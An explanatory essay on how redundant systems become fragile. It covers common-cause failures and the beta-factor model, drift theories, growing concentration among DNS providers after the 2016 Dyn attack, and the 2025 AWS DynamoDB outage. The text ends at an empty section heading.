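# Why systems designed for resilience become fragile over time

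## What redundancy protects against, and how the protection is lost

Redundancy means giving a system more components or paths than normal operation needs, so that some can fail without stopping the service. An airliner has more than one engine for this reason, and a large website runs on servers in more than one building. Power grids, banks, cloud platforms and, more recently, AI services also rely on redundancy. It protects well against faults that strike one component at a time, but poorly against common-cause failures, in which one event or defect disables several supposedly independent components together. Safety researchers have also argued for about forty years that systems lose this protection slowly, as the spares come to share a supplier, a program or a control system. This process is usually called drift, a gradual loss of safety margin through many decisions that each looked reasonable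 when made.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a clear example of spares that have a part in common. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, the units that measure its attitude and movement in space. One was active while the other ran on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby unit as soon as it detected a fault in the active one, a process called failover. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, described the two units as identical in hardware and software.

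About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began on Ariane flight 501, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity grew too large for the standby unit's software to convert into an integer, and that unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same code and was measuring the same flight, shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, according to the inquiry text hosted by Universität Bielefeld. The main computer then treated the failed active unit's diagnostic output as flight data. According to the European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), the engine nozzles swung to their extreme position, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

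Neither unit had a physical fault. Lions traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults. Stopping the processor and handing over to the backup is the right response to a broken chip, but it doesn't help with a software design error, because the backup contains the same error. The code that failed was not needed at that moment. It aligned the units before launch, and on earlier Ariane models it kept running for a while afterwards in case of a late hold in the countdown, a feature that launch crews had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but engineers kept it for commonality with earlier models.

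### What independence is worth

Redundancy reduces risk because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) defines two events as independent if and only if the chance of both happening equals the product of their individual chances. If two pumps fail independently, each with probability p, both fail with probability p². With p = 0.001, a single pump fails once in a thousand demands, and both fail together once in a million.

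When the failures are linked, the chance of losing both pumps is the chance of losing one times the chance of losing the other given that the first has failed. That conditional chance can be anything up to 1, and it was 1 for the two Ariane units on that flight.

Reliability engineers usually handle the in-between cases with the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the de facto standard because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. The model divides a component's failures into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that strike every component in the group at once, and the remaining 1 − β strikes components singly. For a pair, that gives

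joint failure ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where βp is a shared cause disabling both components and the squared term is two separate faults that happen to coincide. Take p = 0.001 and β = 0.05. The shared causes contribute 50 joint failures in a million and the coincidences about 0.9, so the pair fails together about 51 times in a million instead of once. Only one failure in twenty has a shared cause, yet shared causes produce some 98 per cent of the joint failures.

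The same sum for larger values of β, and for groups of three, runs as follows (p = 0.001 throughout, joint failures per million demands):

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two fail | All of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full independence) | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.12 | 121 | 120 |
| 0.20 | 201 | 200 |

Adding a third component barely reduces the probability of joint failure, which would fall another thousandfold if failures were independent. Using better components to cut p tenfold reduces joint failures of a pair only about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected under independence. For a given β, a redundant group can be at most 1/β times as reliable as a single component, or twenty times at β = 0.05.

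The right-hand column is too pessimistic, though, because the model assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. Records from nuclear plants show that some shared causes disable only part of it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide rated the model as reasonably accurate, in some cases, for groups of up to three or four components and too pessimistic for larger ones, for which it recommended models with more parameters. A third or fourth spare therefore still improves reliability, but by much less than p³ suggests.

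*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimated β from some 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations, where operating staff helped sort the failures into independent and dependent ones. It suggested values of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, against 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's 2013 data handbook, whose figures rested mainly on expert judgement and nuclear data. Among shutdown valves, 68 of the 279 dangerous failures that automatic detection had missed belonged to common-cause events. If the new values are nearer the truth, engineers who assumed 5 per cent for a pair of valves were expecting less than half the joint failures they would get. Sites also differed widely. Some installations had no common-cause events for a given type of equipment and others had a great many, so an average β is a poor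 guide to any one plant.

Part of the reason is that components can be linked in very different ways. The guide from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups the links as functional (two pumps draw on the same power supply), spatial (they stand in the same room, and one fire reaches both) and human (the same people designed, installed or maintained them). Ariane's two units had an obvious human link. The guide distinguishes failures caused by these links from cascading failures, in which each component that stops makes the next more likely to stop. In a common-cause failure, the components need not affect one another.

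The links that people create between redundant parts are also the easiest to weaken without buying different equipment. In one of the guide's examples, a plant services three identical pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service. If a technician makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably expose it before anyone repeats it on the last, and possibly before anyone repeats it on the second.

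### Why margins shrink

Several bodies of theory give reasons to expect β to change from the value the designers set. If it stayed constant, a system would be about as fragile in its twentieth year as in its first.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that components can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between steps, so trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. In systems with both, small faults will occasionally combine into a large accident. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, however careful the staff. On this view, adding spares does not reliably prevent them, because each spare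 brings more parts, more switching equipment and more ways for things to interact.

On its own, this theory does not explain how margin is lost over time, since a plant can be complex and tightly coupled on the day it opens. It explains the loss only if complexity and coupling grow. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought they were growing. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that information technology was tying systems together so closely that the effects of a single decision could spread quickly through the whole of society, and gave computerised trading in the Wall Street turbulence of 1987 as an example.

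Rasmussen's main contribution was to explain how everyday work drifts towards danger. He pictured work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and unsafe work. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures push towards the limit of safe work, and because people constantly make small changes to their methods, the organisation slowly drifts in that direction. A safety campaign pushes the other way only while someone keeps it up.

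Redundancy hides a system's drift toward failure, because a breach of one layer of defence has no immediate, visible effect for people to learn from. Whether one department's short cut is dangerous depends on the short cuts other departments are taking, and no single department can see them all. Rasmussen therefore expected layered defences to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever cost pressure dominates. His example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrügge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, hauliers routinely overloaded their trucks, the ship carried excess passengers, and operations managers were pressing for time. Each was economising within its own part of the business. Together they raised the risk, and the crew's docking routine then triggered the accident.

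Sidney Dekker built on this in *Drift into Failure* (2011), emphasizing how small each departure from the old practice is. Nothing bad follows, and the new practice becomes the norm from which people measure the next departure. One of the book's cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in the tail wore out. Over the years, the airline had lengthened the interval between greasings of that part several times, and the regulator had accepted the changes.

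David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, adds what he calls the law of stretched systems: organisations tend to run every system at its capacity, and they use each improvement to increase output or pace instead of keeping it as slack. Rasmussen had noticed much the same thing with ships' radar and anti-lock brakes, where users adapted to the wider safety margin and used it up. Redundancy is vulnerable to this because a spare looks idle even when it is doing its job. Suppose a company has two data lines, each half full, so either can carry all the traffic if the other fails. Once traffic grows until both are 70 per cent full, neither line can carry it all. The company still has two lines, but it has lost its backup without anyone deciding to give it up.

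In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle reached a related conclusion using a model with no managers or workers. They studied a simplified forest, a square grid with 32 cells to a side, in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards. With random planting, yield rises with density until the trees join into one connected mass, then collapses as density increases further. With deliberate planting, the forester can leave firebreaks between dense stands and raise the yield above 0.9.

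In the model, the best design puts many firebreaks where sparks fall often and leaves large unbroken stands where they are rare. Such a forest loses very little to the fires its planner expected. But if sparks start falling evenly, big fires can become more frequent than small ones, and if a single tree grows in a gap that should be bare, fire spreads through the break into the next stand. Carlson and Doyle also tried planting one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. These small, individually sensible decisions also produced dense, cellular forests that depend on their breaks. Planting fewer trees protects against planting errors or multiple sparks but yields somewhat less timber. Carlson and Doyle stressed that the model does not represent any real system, including forests.

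*Complexity and robustness* (2002) contains the phrase now associated with this work, "robust yet fragile". Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, defined robustness only with respect to a stated set of disturbances, so the same system can be robust to one set and fragile to another. The earlier paper on the toy forest gave computer networks as an example: they keep working after the loss of a router or a line but are extremely sensitive to bugs in the network software. Alderson and Doyle considered redundancy "a limited and blunt tool", good against unreliable components and of little use against changes in the surroundings. They considered automated control the main source of fragility, because the machinery that keeps a system steady can do extreme damage when it fails or when someone hijacks it. In network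 and cloud engineering, much of that machinery is in the control plane, the part of a system that configures and directs the rest, including the part that carries users' traffic.

Rasmussen's paper attributes fragility to eroding margins, but in the forest model even a perfectly maintained forest is fragile at its optimum. Alderson and Doyle describe how fragility can develop over time, as designers respond to each new fragility with more control machinery, which brings fragilities of its own.

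### Telling drift from hindsight

All of these ideas face the objection that drift is easy to see after an accident. Investigators work backwards from the accident to the decisions that led to it. Any organisation with a budget will have made plenty of decisions that saved money, and some will seem to fit the pattern. Organisations that made similar decisions without an accident are seldom investigated. Rasmussen's evidence has this weakness because it comes from the court reports on the Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrügge and Chernobyl disasters. He noted on his diagram of the Zeebrügge ferry case that analysts can easily trace the pattern, while the people making the decisions very likely could not. This is a fair explanation of why sensible managers give up safety margins, but it is also a reason to distrust the pattern as proof. Rasmussen also held that if someone had prevented the particular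 trigger, another would very likely have set off the accident later, which no study of the accident itself can confirm.

A single failure, however large, shows only that a weakness existed, and the weakness may be as old as the system. Evidence of drift has to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of the same margin at two or more dates, or a record of the decisions that removed a margin, showing what each one gave up and why it looked reasonable.

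The Ariane inquiry records that engineers had analysed which operations could trigger the type of error that proved fatal and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent and believed that the three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they reversed an earlier plan to include the real units in full flight simulations and used software stand-ins instead. The inquiry accepted their reasons as technically valid but judged the change a definite risk. These decisions show drift in the testing, but the two units had never been independent of each other's software errors.

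The oil and gas figures from Hauge and colleagues also fail the test, but for a different reason. The estimate of β rose from 5 to 12 per cent when a count of failures replaced a judgement, so the valves may have been equally prone to shared failures all along.

Idaho National Laboratory has tracked common-cause failures at American nuclear plants for the regulator, in a database with events going back to 1980. The data suggest that these failures have become less likely over time, not more. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) compared estimates based on 1991–2005 with estimates based on 1997–2015. For components in pairs, the probability that a failure was a joint one with a shared cause fell from about 0.04 to about 0.02. For components in groups of three, the probability that a failure involved all three through a shared cause fell from about 0.009 to 0.005.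 The two periods overlap by nine years, which if anything makes the change look smaller. Earlier updates in the same series had already dropped the 1980s data because common-cause events were so much more frequent then.

So spares can become more independent with age. Nuclear power is unusual in having a regulator that collects these events and publishes the numbers. The same trend may not hold for websites or cloud platforms, where no comparable count is public. But the nuclear trend does refute the strongest version of the drift idea, that complex systems inevitably decay.

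### Measuring concentration

For internet services, the safety margin is often the number of independent providers. Concentration is the degree to which a few providers supply most of a market or carry most of its traffic. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares.

In a market with three firms whose shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 if shares are written as fractions, or 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800 if they are written as percentages. Both scales are in common use, and a single firm with the whole market would score 1 on the first and 10,000 on the second. The fractional version is the chance that two customers picked at random use the same provider. If a company chose its main supplier and its backup at random, in proportion to market share, there would be a 38 per cent chance that both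 were the same firm, leaving it without a backup.

Sources differ on how high an index must be before a market counts as "highly concentrated", and the American threshold has changed twice since 1982. The merger guidelines set it at 1,800 that year and kept it there until 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. The 2010 edition raised it to 2,500 and classed markets between 1,500 and 2,500 as moderately concentrated, according to *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. In 2023 the agencies returned to 1,800, and they now presume a merger illegal if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100. The 2010 presumption had required an index above 2,500 and an increase of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market of five equal firms, with an index of 2,000, was therefore highly concentrated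 in 2009 and moderately concentrated in 2011, with the same market shares.

To detect drift, the direction of the index matters more than its label, so the index has to be calculated for the same market, in the same way, at two dates. Even so, a rising index is not quite the same as lost redundancy. Each customer may gain by moving to the most reliable provider, while all of them together become exposed to its failures. The index also counts only the firms that customers deal with directly. If the three firms in the example all rent their machines from a fourth, the index is still 3,800, but one fault at the fourth can stop the whole market.

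## The domain name system: many servers, few operators

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. If nobody can look up a website's name, most users cannot reach the site, even when its servers are running normally. The system dates from 1983, and its designers gave it a lot of redundancy. Researchers have also used the same method to measure dependence in it at different dates, so it offers a better test of drift than most systems.

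### From a name to an address

When someone enters www.example.org in a browser, the computer passes the name to a resolver, a server that does the searching. Internet access companies run most resolvers, and Google and Cloudflare, among others, offer public ones. A resolver that does not already know the answer reads the name from right to left:

1. It asks a root server, which replies with the servers for names ending in .org.
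2. It asks one of those top-level servers, which replies with the servers that answer for example.org.
3. It asks one of the authoritative servers for example.org, which hold the records that the site's owner has entered, and receives the address.

The resolver gives the browser the address and keeps a copy for a period the site's owner sets, so the next person to ask gets an immediate answer.

Twelve organisations, including Verisign, NASA and the University of Maryland, run the 13 named root servers. These 13 names cover far more than 13 machines because most of them use anycast, in which machines in many places share one address and the network delivers each query to a nearby one. Verisign also runs .com and .net, and a national registry usually runs a country's ending, as SIDN does for the Dutch .nl. The owner of each domain under these endings chooses who answers queries for it.

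The DNS specification requires at least two authoritative servers for every domain. In *Selection and Operation of Secondary DNS Servers*, Elz, Bush and colleagues (1997) advised placing them far apart and connecting them to the internet by different routes. They warned that if all the servers were in the same room, building or local network, which they called unfortunately common, a single power cut or broken link could make every one unreachable. They recommended three servers for most organisations and four or five where reliability matters more. With only two, a domain depends on one server whenever the other is out for a long repair. Large numbers add little benefit and make it more likely that one server will go wrong unnoticed.

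To get a distant copy hosted, they suggested that two organisations of similar size each run a secondary server for the other. This was cheap, and it also meant that the copies had different owners and staff.

Most owners of popular sites now hire a specialist company to run their name servers instead. Allman (2018), in *Comments on DNS Robustness*, pointed out that such companies have expertise and widely spread data centres that an ordinary organisation lacks. A site that moves to one may list four name servers in four cities and so follow the 1997 advice on distance. But one company runs all four, usually with the same software and control plane. The advice protects against the failure of a shared building or cable, but not against a failure at the shared operator.

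### The attack on Dyn

Dyn was an American company that ran authoritative servers for other businesses. On 21 October 2016, attackers launched a distributed denial-of-service attack against it, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that genuine requests cannot get through. Much of the traffic came from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices such as cameras and home routers.

According to Dyn's account (2016), published five days later, the first wave ran from about 11:10 to 13:20 UTC. It began in several regions at once, then abruptly concentrated on Dyn's sites in the eastern United States. A second, more global wave ran from about 15:50 to 17:00, and some effects lasted until about 20:30. Dark Reading's *DDoS On Dyn Used Malicious TCP, UDP Traffic* (2016) reported that websites were disrupted for nearly nine hours.

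Dyn estimated that up to 100,000 malicious devices took part. Ordinary resolvers that got no reply retried their queries, which pushed traffic to between 10 and 20 times its normal volume. Elz and colleagues had noted the cause of this problem in 1997, which was that resolvers usually stored answers but did not record when a lookup got none, so failed lookups kept adding load.

Stored answers also gave users some protection. *When the Dike Breaks* (Moura, Heidemann and colleagues, 2018) found that when an attack blocks half of all queries, nearly every client still gets through, thanks to stored answers and retries. When it blocks 90 per cent, up to half of clients can withstand an attack that outlasts the stored answers.

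*A quick look at the attack on Dyn* (Candela, 2016) lists Twitter, GitHub, Reddit, Spotify, Netflix, the New York Times, Airbnb and PayPal among the services that people could not reach. The attackers did not attack these companies' own web servers. Twitter depended on Dyn alone for DNS, so having several name servers protected it if one machine failed but not if Dyn was attacked. Allman noted that Dyn's use of anycast did limit the damage, since the attack hit some regions much harder than others.

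Some sites failed because a company they relied on used Dyn. Pinterest used Fastly, a content delivery network (a company that keeps copies of websites' pages close to their users), and Fastly used Dyn. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) uses this chain as its example of indirect dependence. In a talk on the same work, Kashaf and colleagues put the number of affected domains at 178,000.

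### What websites changed afterwards

To find out whether websites' dependence on companies like Dyn was growing, Kashaf and colleagues took the 100,000 most popular websites of December 2016 and compared their suppliers in 2016 and 2020. They worked out whether an outside company ran a site's name servers by comparing the servers' names with the site's own name, the other names on its security certificate and administrative records. The method made no mistakes on 100 sites they checked by hand, but they could not classify 18 per cent of sites in the 2020 survey and left them out. They called a site critically dependent if it relied on one outside provider with no alternative.

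In 2020, 89 per cent of the top 100,000 sites used an outside DNS provider and 85 per cent were critically dependent on one. Among the top 100 the figures were 49 and 28 per cent. The changes since 2016, as percentages of the sites in each group, were:

| Change, 2016 to 2020 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers to one outside provider | 0.0 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
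| One outside provider to own servers | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Gave up a second provider | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Added a second provider | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Net change in critical dependence | −2.0 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +4.7 |

Only the top 100 websites improved, and in that group one percentage point is one website. Dyn's own customers reacted to the attack. Twitter added its own DNS servers, and Dyn's share of the top 100,000 sites fell from 2 to 0.6 per cent. Of the top 100 sites in 2020, 17 per cent still used Dyn but only 2 per cent relied on it alone. Kashaf and colleagues concluded that only a few companies, those the attack had hit directly, had acted on its lessons.

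The table overstates the loss of safety in one respect. Kashaf and colleagues counted a site that ran its own name servers as free of critical dependence, even if those servers were two old machines. Some of the 10.7 per cent that moved to one provider probably became less likely to fail, but an outage at that provider would now take them down along with its other customers.

The study found that DNS provision had become more concentrated. An outage at the three largest providers could have taken down 29.3 per cent of the sites in 2016 and 40 per cent in 2020. The number of providers needed to cover 80 per cent of sites fell from 2,705 to 54, though that count includes many small providers and depends heavily on how the researchers classified them.

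Cloudflare, the largest DNS provider in 2020, was the sole provider for 23 per cent of popular sites, and almost none of its customers had a backup. Cloudflare shields sites from floods of traffic by passing their DNS queries through its own network, which at the time ruled out a second provider. This made sense as protection against attacks, but it also removed a layer of redundancy.

This market would not count as highly concentrated under American merger guidelines. One provider has 23 per cent and the top three have about 40, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) can't exceed about 1,200 on its 10,000-point scale, well below the threshold of 1,800. Thousands of small providers and self-run servers keep the index low, but they would not help Cloudflare's customers during a Cloudflare failure.

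Allman's data cover a longer period, with monthly records from 2009 to 2018 for popular domains ending in .com, .net and .org. Individually, the domains seemed to become more resilient, as fewer kept all their name servers in a single block of 256 neighbouring addresses. Allman warned that this trend might be misleading, because a check of network routes in April 2018 found many servers in different blocks behind the same final router. On that stricter test, about 28 per cent of domains fell short of the minimum.

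Meanwhile, the domains came to share more infrastructure. Allman grouped those whose name servers were in exactly the same address blocks. By April 2018, half of all the domains belonged to groups with at least 3,000 other members, more than 25 times the April 2009 figure. The largest group had grown from 34,000 domains to 71,000, all of them Cloudflare customers by the end. Ten groups held over 20 per cent of popular domains, on at most 18 networks. Anycast lets one address lead to machines on several continents, so these counts understate how well the system would survive a local fault.

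Both sets of measurements show drift, with more sites relying on fewer operators over time. The decisions behind this made sense for each site owner, much like the decisions in Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrügge ferry.

### Dependence at one remove

A site owner who reviews only direct suppliers will miss some dependencies on DNS operators. A certificate authority issues the certificates that vouch for websites' identities. A browser may ask the authority whether it has cancelled a certificate, which requires looking up the authority's server in DNS. DigiCert, the largest authority in 2020, relied on one DNS company, DNSMadeEasy. DNSMadeEasy could affect about 1 per cent of the top 100,000 sites directly, but 25 per cent through DigiCert. For most of those sites' owners, this was probably a hidden dependency, one they had not recorded or did not know of.

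With these links included, three DNS providers could affect 72 per cent of sites rather than 40 per cent. The higher figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because a browser that gets no reply about a certificate may load the page anyway.

Some certificate authorities became less dependent on outside DNS providers between 2016 and 2020. Of the 70 that Kashaf and colleagues tracked, nine moved from a single outside provider to their own servers, and the number critically dependent on one outside provider fell from 24 to 18. DigiCert, whose choice mattered most, instead went from two DNS arrangements to one.

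Certificates themselves come from few suppliers. The three largest authorities could affect 26 per cent of the top 100,000 sites in 2016 and 46 per cent in 2020, but much of that rise reflects the spread of encryption. Among sites that used certificates, their reach grew from roughly 55 to 60 per cent. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) examined popular sites in the European Union and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) in February 2025. Let's Encrypt, a free and largely automated authority that ranked behind DigiCert in 2020, had issued just over 40 per cent of the certificates in each group, and the top three had issued 70 to 75 per cent. These samples differ too much from the 2020 one to show a trend. If an authority stops working, its existing certificates stay valid until they expire, which gives site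 owners time to switch, but over 60 per cent of those in the sample last only about 90 days. Wrong information about whether a certificate is valid can cause trouble sooner. In 2016 the authority GlobalSign mistakenly marked valid certificates as cancelled, and because computers had stored that information, some sites had trouble for over a week.

### Who sends the questions

Resolver traffic can also be concentrated among a few operators. In *Clouding up the Internet*, Moura, Castro and colleagues (2020) counted queries to the servers for .nl and New Zealand's .nz during one week in each of 2018, 2019 and 2020, and queries to one of the root servers on one day in each year. Five companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Cloudflare) sent about a third of the .nl queries and slightly less of the .nz ones. More than 37,000 other networks sent the rest. The five companies sent only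 8.7 per cent of the queries to the root server, perhaps because it receives queries from more places where these companies are less established.

The .nl share barely moved in those years, so this is weak evidence of drift. The figures also do not measure users, because a resolver passes on a query only when it has no stored answer. Moura and colleagues also found a benefit. In December 2019 Google changed its resolvers to reveal less of each name to the servers they query, and all their users gained privacy at once. The researchers added that a faulty change would spread just as fast.

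### Newer evidence from government websites

The surveys by Kashaf, Allman and Moura describe the internet of 2020 and earlier. For *Assessing Resilience in Authoritative DNS Infrastructure Supporting Government Services* (2025), Septiadi, Lyu and colleagues collected data in November 2025 on about 7,300 government domains in Australia, Brazil, France, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They scored each domain from 1 to 5 on 18 points, such as who hosts the servers, how many there are and whether they use anycast. American domains averaged 3.5 and British ones about 2.8.

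The scores show a trade-off between national control and redundancy. Indonesia requires government services to use the national data centre, and it scored well on where its servers are and who runs them. But Indonesia, Brazil and France often scored lowest on the number of separate servers and networks they used. Australia and the United Kingdom rely on American cloud companies, which lowered their ownership scores but gave them better redundancy. The ranking depends partly on the scoring, which gives full marks to state-owned hosts and fewer to foreign ones.

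Of 273 Australian government domains, 57 listed only two authoritative servers, each on a single machine, which is the minimum the specification allows. State-owned bodies hosted the primary server, which holds the master copy of the records, for 37 domains, always on a single machine without anycast. The 33 domains whose primary server was with Cloudflare had three addresses each, all with anycast. If a primary server fails, the other servers keep answering from their copies for a time, but nobody can update the records until it returns.

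All this is one snapshot, so it can't show whether government DNS is getting better or worse.

### The case for large operators

The Australian figures support the usual reply to worries about concentration, that large operators can withstand attacks that would disable small ones. Dyn had its defences fully in place about two hours into the first wave, and it largely recovered from the second in 70 minutes. Few companies running their own name servers could have done that. Allman likewise writes in slides on the 2018 study that "concentration is not wholly bad". Kashaf and colleagues had no data on providers' capacity, so their figures count the sites that would fail with a provider but don't estimate how likely the provider is to fail.

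Attacks and internal faults can still disrupt large DNS operators. An attack on Amazon's DNS service in 2019 lasted eight hours and disrupted other Amazon services that relied on it. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's internal DNS set off an outage.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Suppose 1,000 sites run their own name servers, and each is unreachable for ten hours a year at unrelated times. If they all move to one provider that fails for one hour a year, each site gains nine hours of service, and the total loss drops from 10,000 site-hours to 1,000. But where about one site used to be down at any moment, all 1,000 are now down together for one hour a year. That is plainly a good trade for a shop, but a worse one for a country whose hospitals, banks and emergency information are among the 1,000, because people can no longer turn to an alternative. Kashaf and colleagues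 found that 46 per cent of the 200 largest American hospitals each depended on a single outside DNS provider.

Using two large operators would keep most of the gain and remove most of the shared risk, but the owner must keep two sets of records matching, and some providers do not support it. Going back to self-run servers does not by itself remove the shared risk. Facebook ran its own name servers, so they had a single operator, just as Twitter's had in 2016. Huston and Zhang (2026) recount in *The Internet Runs on Names* how a routine configuration change in October 2021 caused Facebook's network to stop announcing the routes to those servers. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours, and the company's internal login systems also failed because they relied on DNS.

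Huston and Zhang argue that DNS has become more fragile because companies now use it for a new purpose. Its designers meant it to look up fairly stable addresses, but content delivery networks now use it as a control plane, steering each visitor to a suitable machine from moment to moment. Nobody planned this change, which happened through a series of steps that each met an immediate need.

One drawback of steering is that it works only if answers expire quickly. When Huston and Zhang looked up the Australian broadcaster ABC's website, the final address was valid for eight seconds. In the 2018 experiments by Moura and colleagues, stored answers protected many users during attacks, but a site with an eight-second answer has almost none of that protection. Huston and Zhang say that nobody has systematically measured these lifetimes along the whole chain of lookups, so the loss of protection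 is plausible but unquantified.

### A decentralised protocol and a centralised service

Elz and colleagues' 1997 advice belongs to the series of documents in which engineers publish the internet's standards. In a later document in the series, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), Nottingham argued that standards bodies have only a limited ability to prevent many kinds of centralisation, although they can help to reduce it. Nottingham defines centralisation as a state in which one entity, or a small group, can exclusively watch, control or profit from a function of the internet.

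DNS shows how a decentralised protocol can support a much less decentralised service. Anyone can run a name server, and every owner chooses who answers for their domain, but millions of owners have freely chosen the same few companies. No standard prevents this, and the rule that each domain must have two servers does not specify who should own them.

Allman proposed two modest repairs. Registries could refuse any domain whose name servers are all in one address block, which would catch the worst cases but miss domains that rely on one company with several blocks. DNS could also add a backup record listing servers that resolvers would try only when the main ones are unreachable. A small site could then keep its usual provider and list another company's servers, or a machine of its own, as the backup.

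## Cloud regions: Amazon's October 2025 outage and the limits of separate data centres

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and databases, and their customers share the buildings, networks and control software behind them. The largest provider is Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 19 and 20 October 2025, an error in the DNS records of one AWS database disrupted the company's Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS ran three copies of the program that wrote those records so that a local fault would not stop it. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) named Slack, Snapchat and the software company Atlassian among the businesses affected.

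### What regions and zones contain

A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, such as AWS's us-east-1 in Northern Virginia. Most regions contain at least three availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres with their own power and networking, so a fire, flood or power cut in one should leave the others running. AWS keeps a region's zones within about 100 kilometres of one another, close enough for a database to copy every change to a second zone before confirming it, with a delay of only a few thousandths of a second. Regions are usually much farther apart, so copies between them tend to lag. Customers who want to survive the loss of a whole region must arrange and pay for a second one.

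AWS engineers once considered linking their second region, in Ireland, to the first in one seamless global network, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). The storage service S3 would have become "one big S3", with the same data editable from either region. The engineers chose isolated regions instead.

Separate zones help only if the remaining ones have enough capacity to take over. Suppose a service needs 600 servers at its busiest and spreads them over three zones. With 200 in each zone, losing one leaves the service 200 short. With 300 in each, it still has 600 after a loss, but the customer pays for 900. The cheaper arrangement can also work if the customer can start 200 new servers during the outage, when many other customers want to do the same.

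The control plane starts servers, creates databases, edits DNS records and changes permissions, while the data plane carries users' traffic. If only the control plane fails, running servers keep serving web pages, but nobody can start new ones. AWS (2022) treats control planes and data planes, like zones and regions, as boundaries for isolating faults. AWS re:Post, the company's help site, recommends static stability, meaning that a system keeps working without changes while something it depends on is down. The arrangement with 900 servers has this property, unlike the one with 600.

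### Three copies and an empty record

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses inside many of its own services. Most requests to it in Northern Virginia go to a single public name. That name points to a large, changing fleet of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. Each region has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so software maintains them.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes two such programs. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a plan listing which load balancers should answer for each name and what share of traffic each should take. The DNS Enactor writes the plan into Route 53, the company's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in three different zones, so updates can continue if a zone fails.

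The outage began when two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the last one applied. It then started working through the list of names, but ran unusually slowly because it had to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly finished the whole list. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
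4. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its only check on the plan's age was by then out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This removed every address from DynamoDB's main name.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

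The three Enactors had separate power supplies, but they ran the same procedure on the same records. They also took their plans from one Planner, which AWS says makes a single plan for the region because this simplifies the management of shared capacity. The failure required more than one Enactor, since a single one applying plans in order could not have overwritten a newer plan with an older one. This fits Perrow's argument that each spare adds ways for parts to interact. AWS still had reason to run several, because a single Enactor would have stopped whenever its zone did. A safer design would check the plan's age at the moment of writing.

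AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition, which suggests that other regions were running the same defective code. It called the defect latent, meaning that it existed before anything triggered it, but did not say when it was introduced. The outage is therefore evidence of a weakness in the DNS automation, but not that the automation had become more fragile over time.

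### Why recovery took all day

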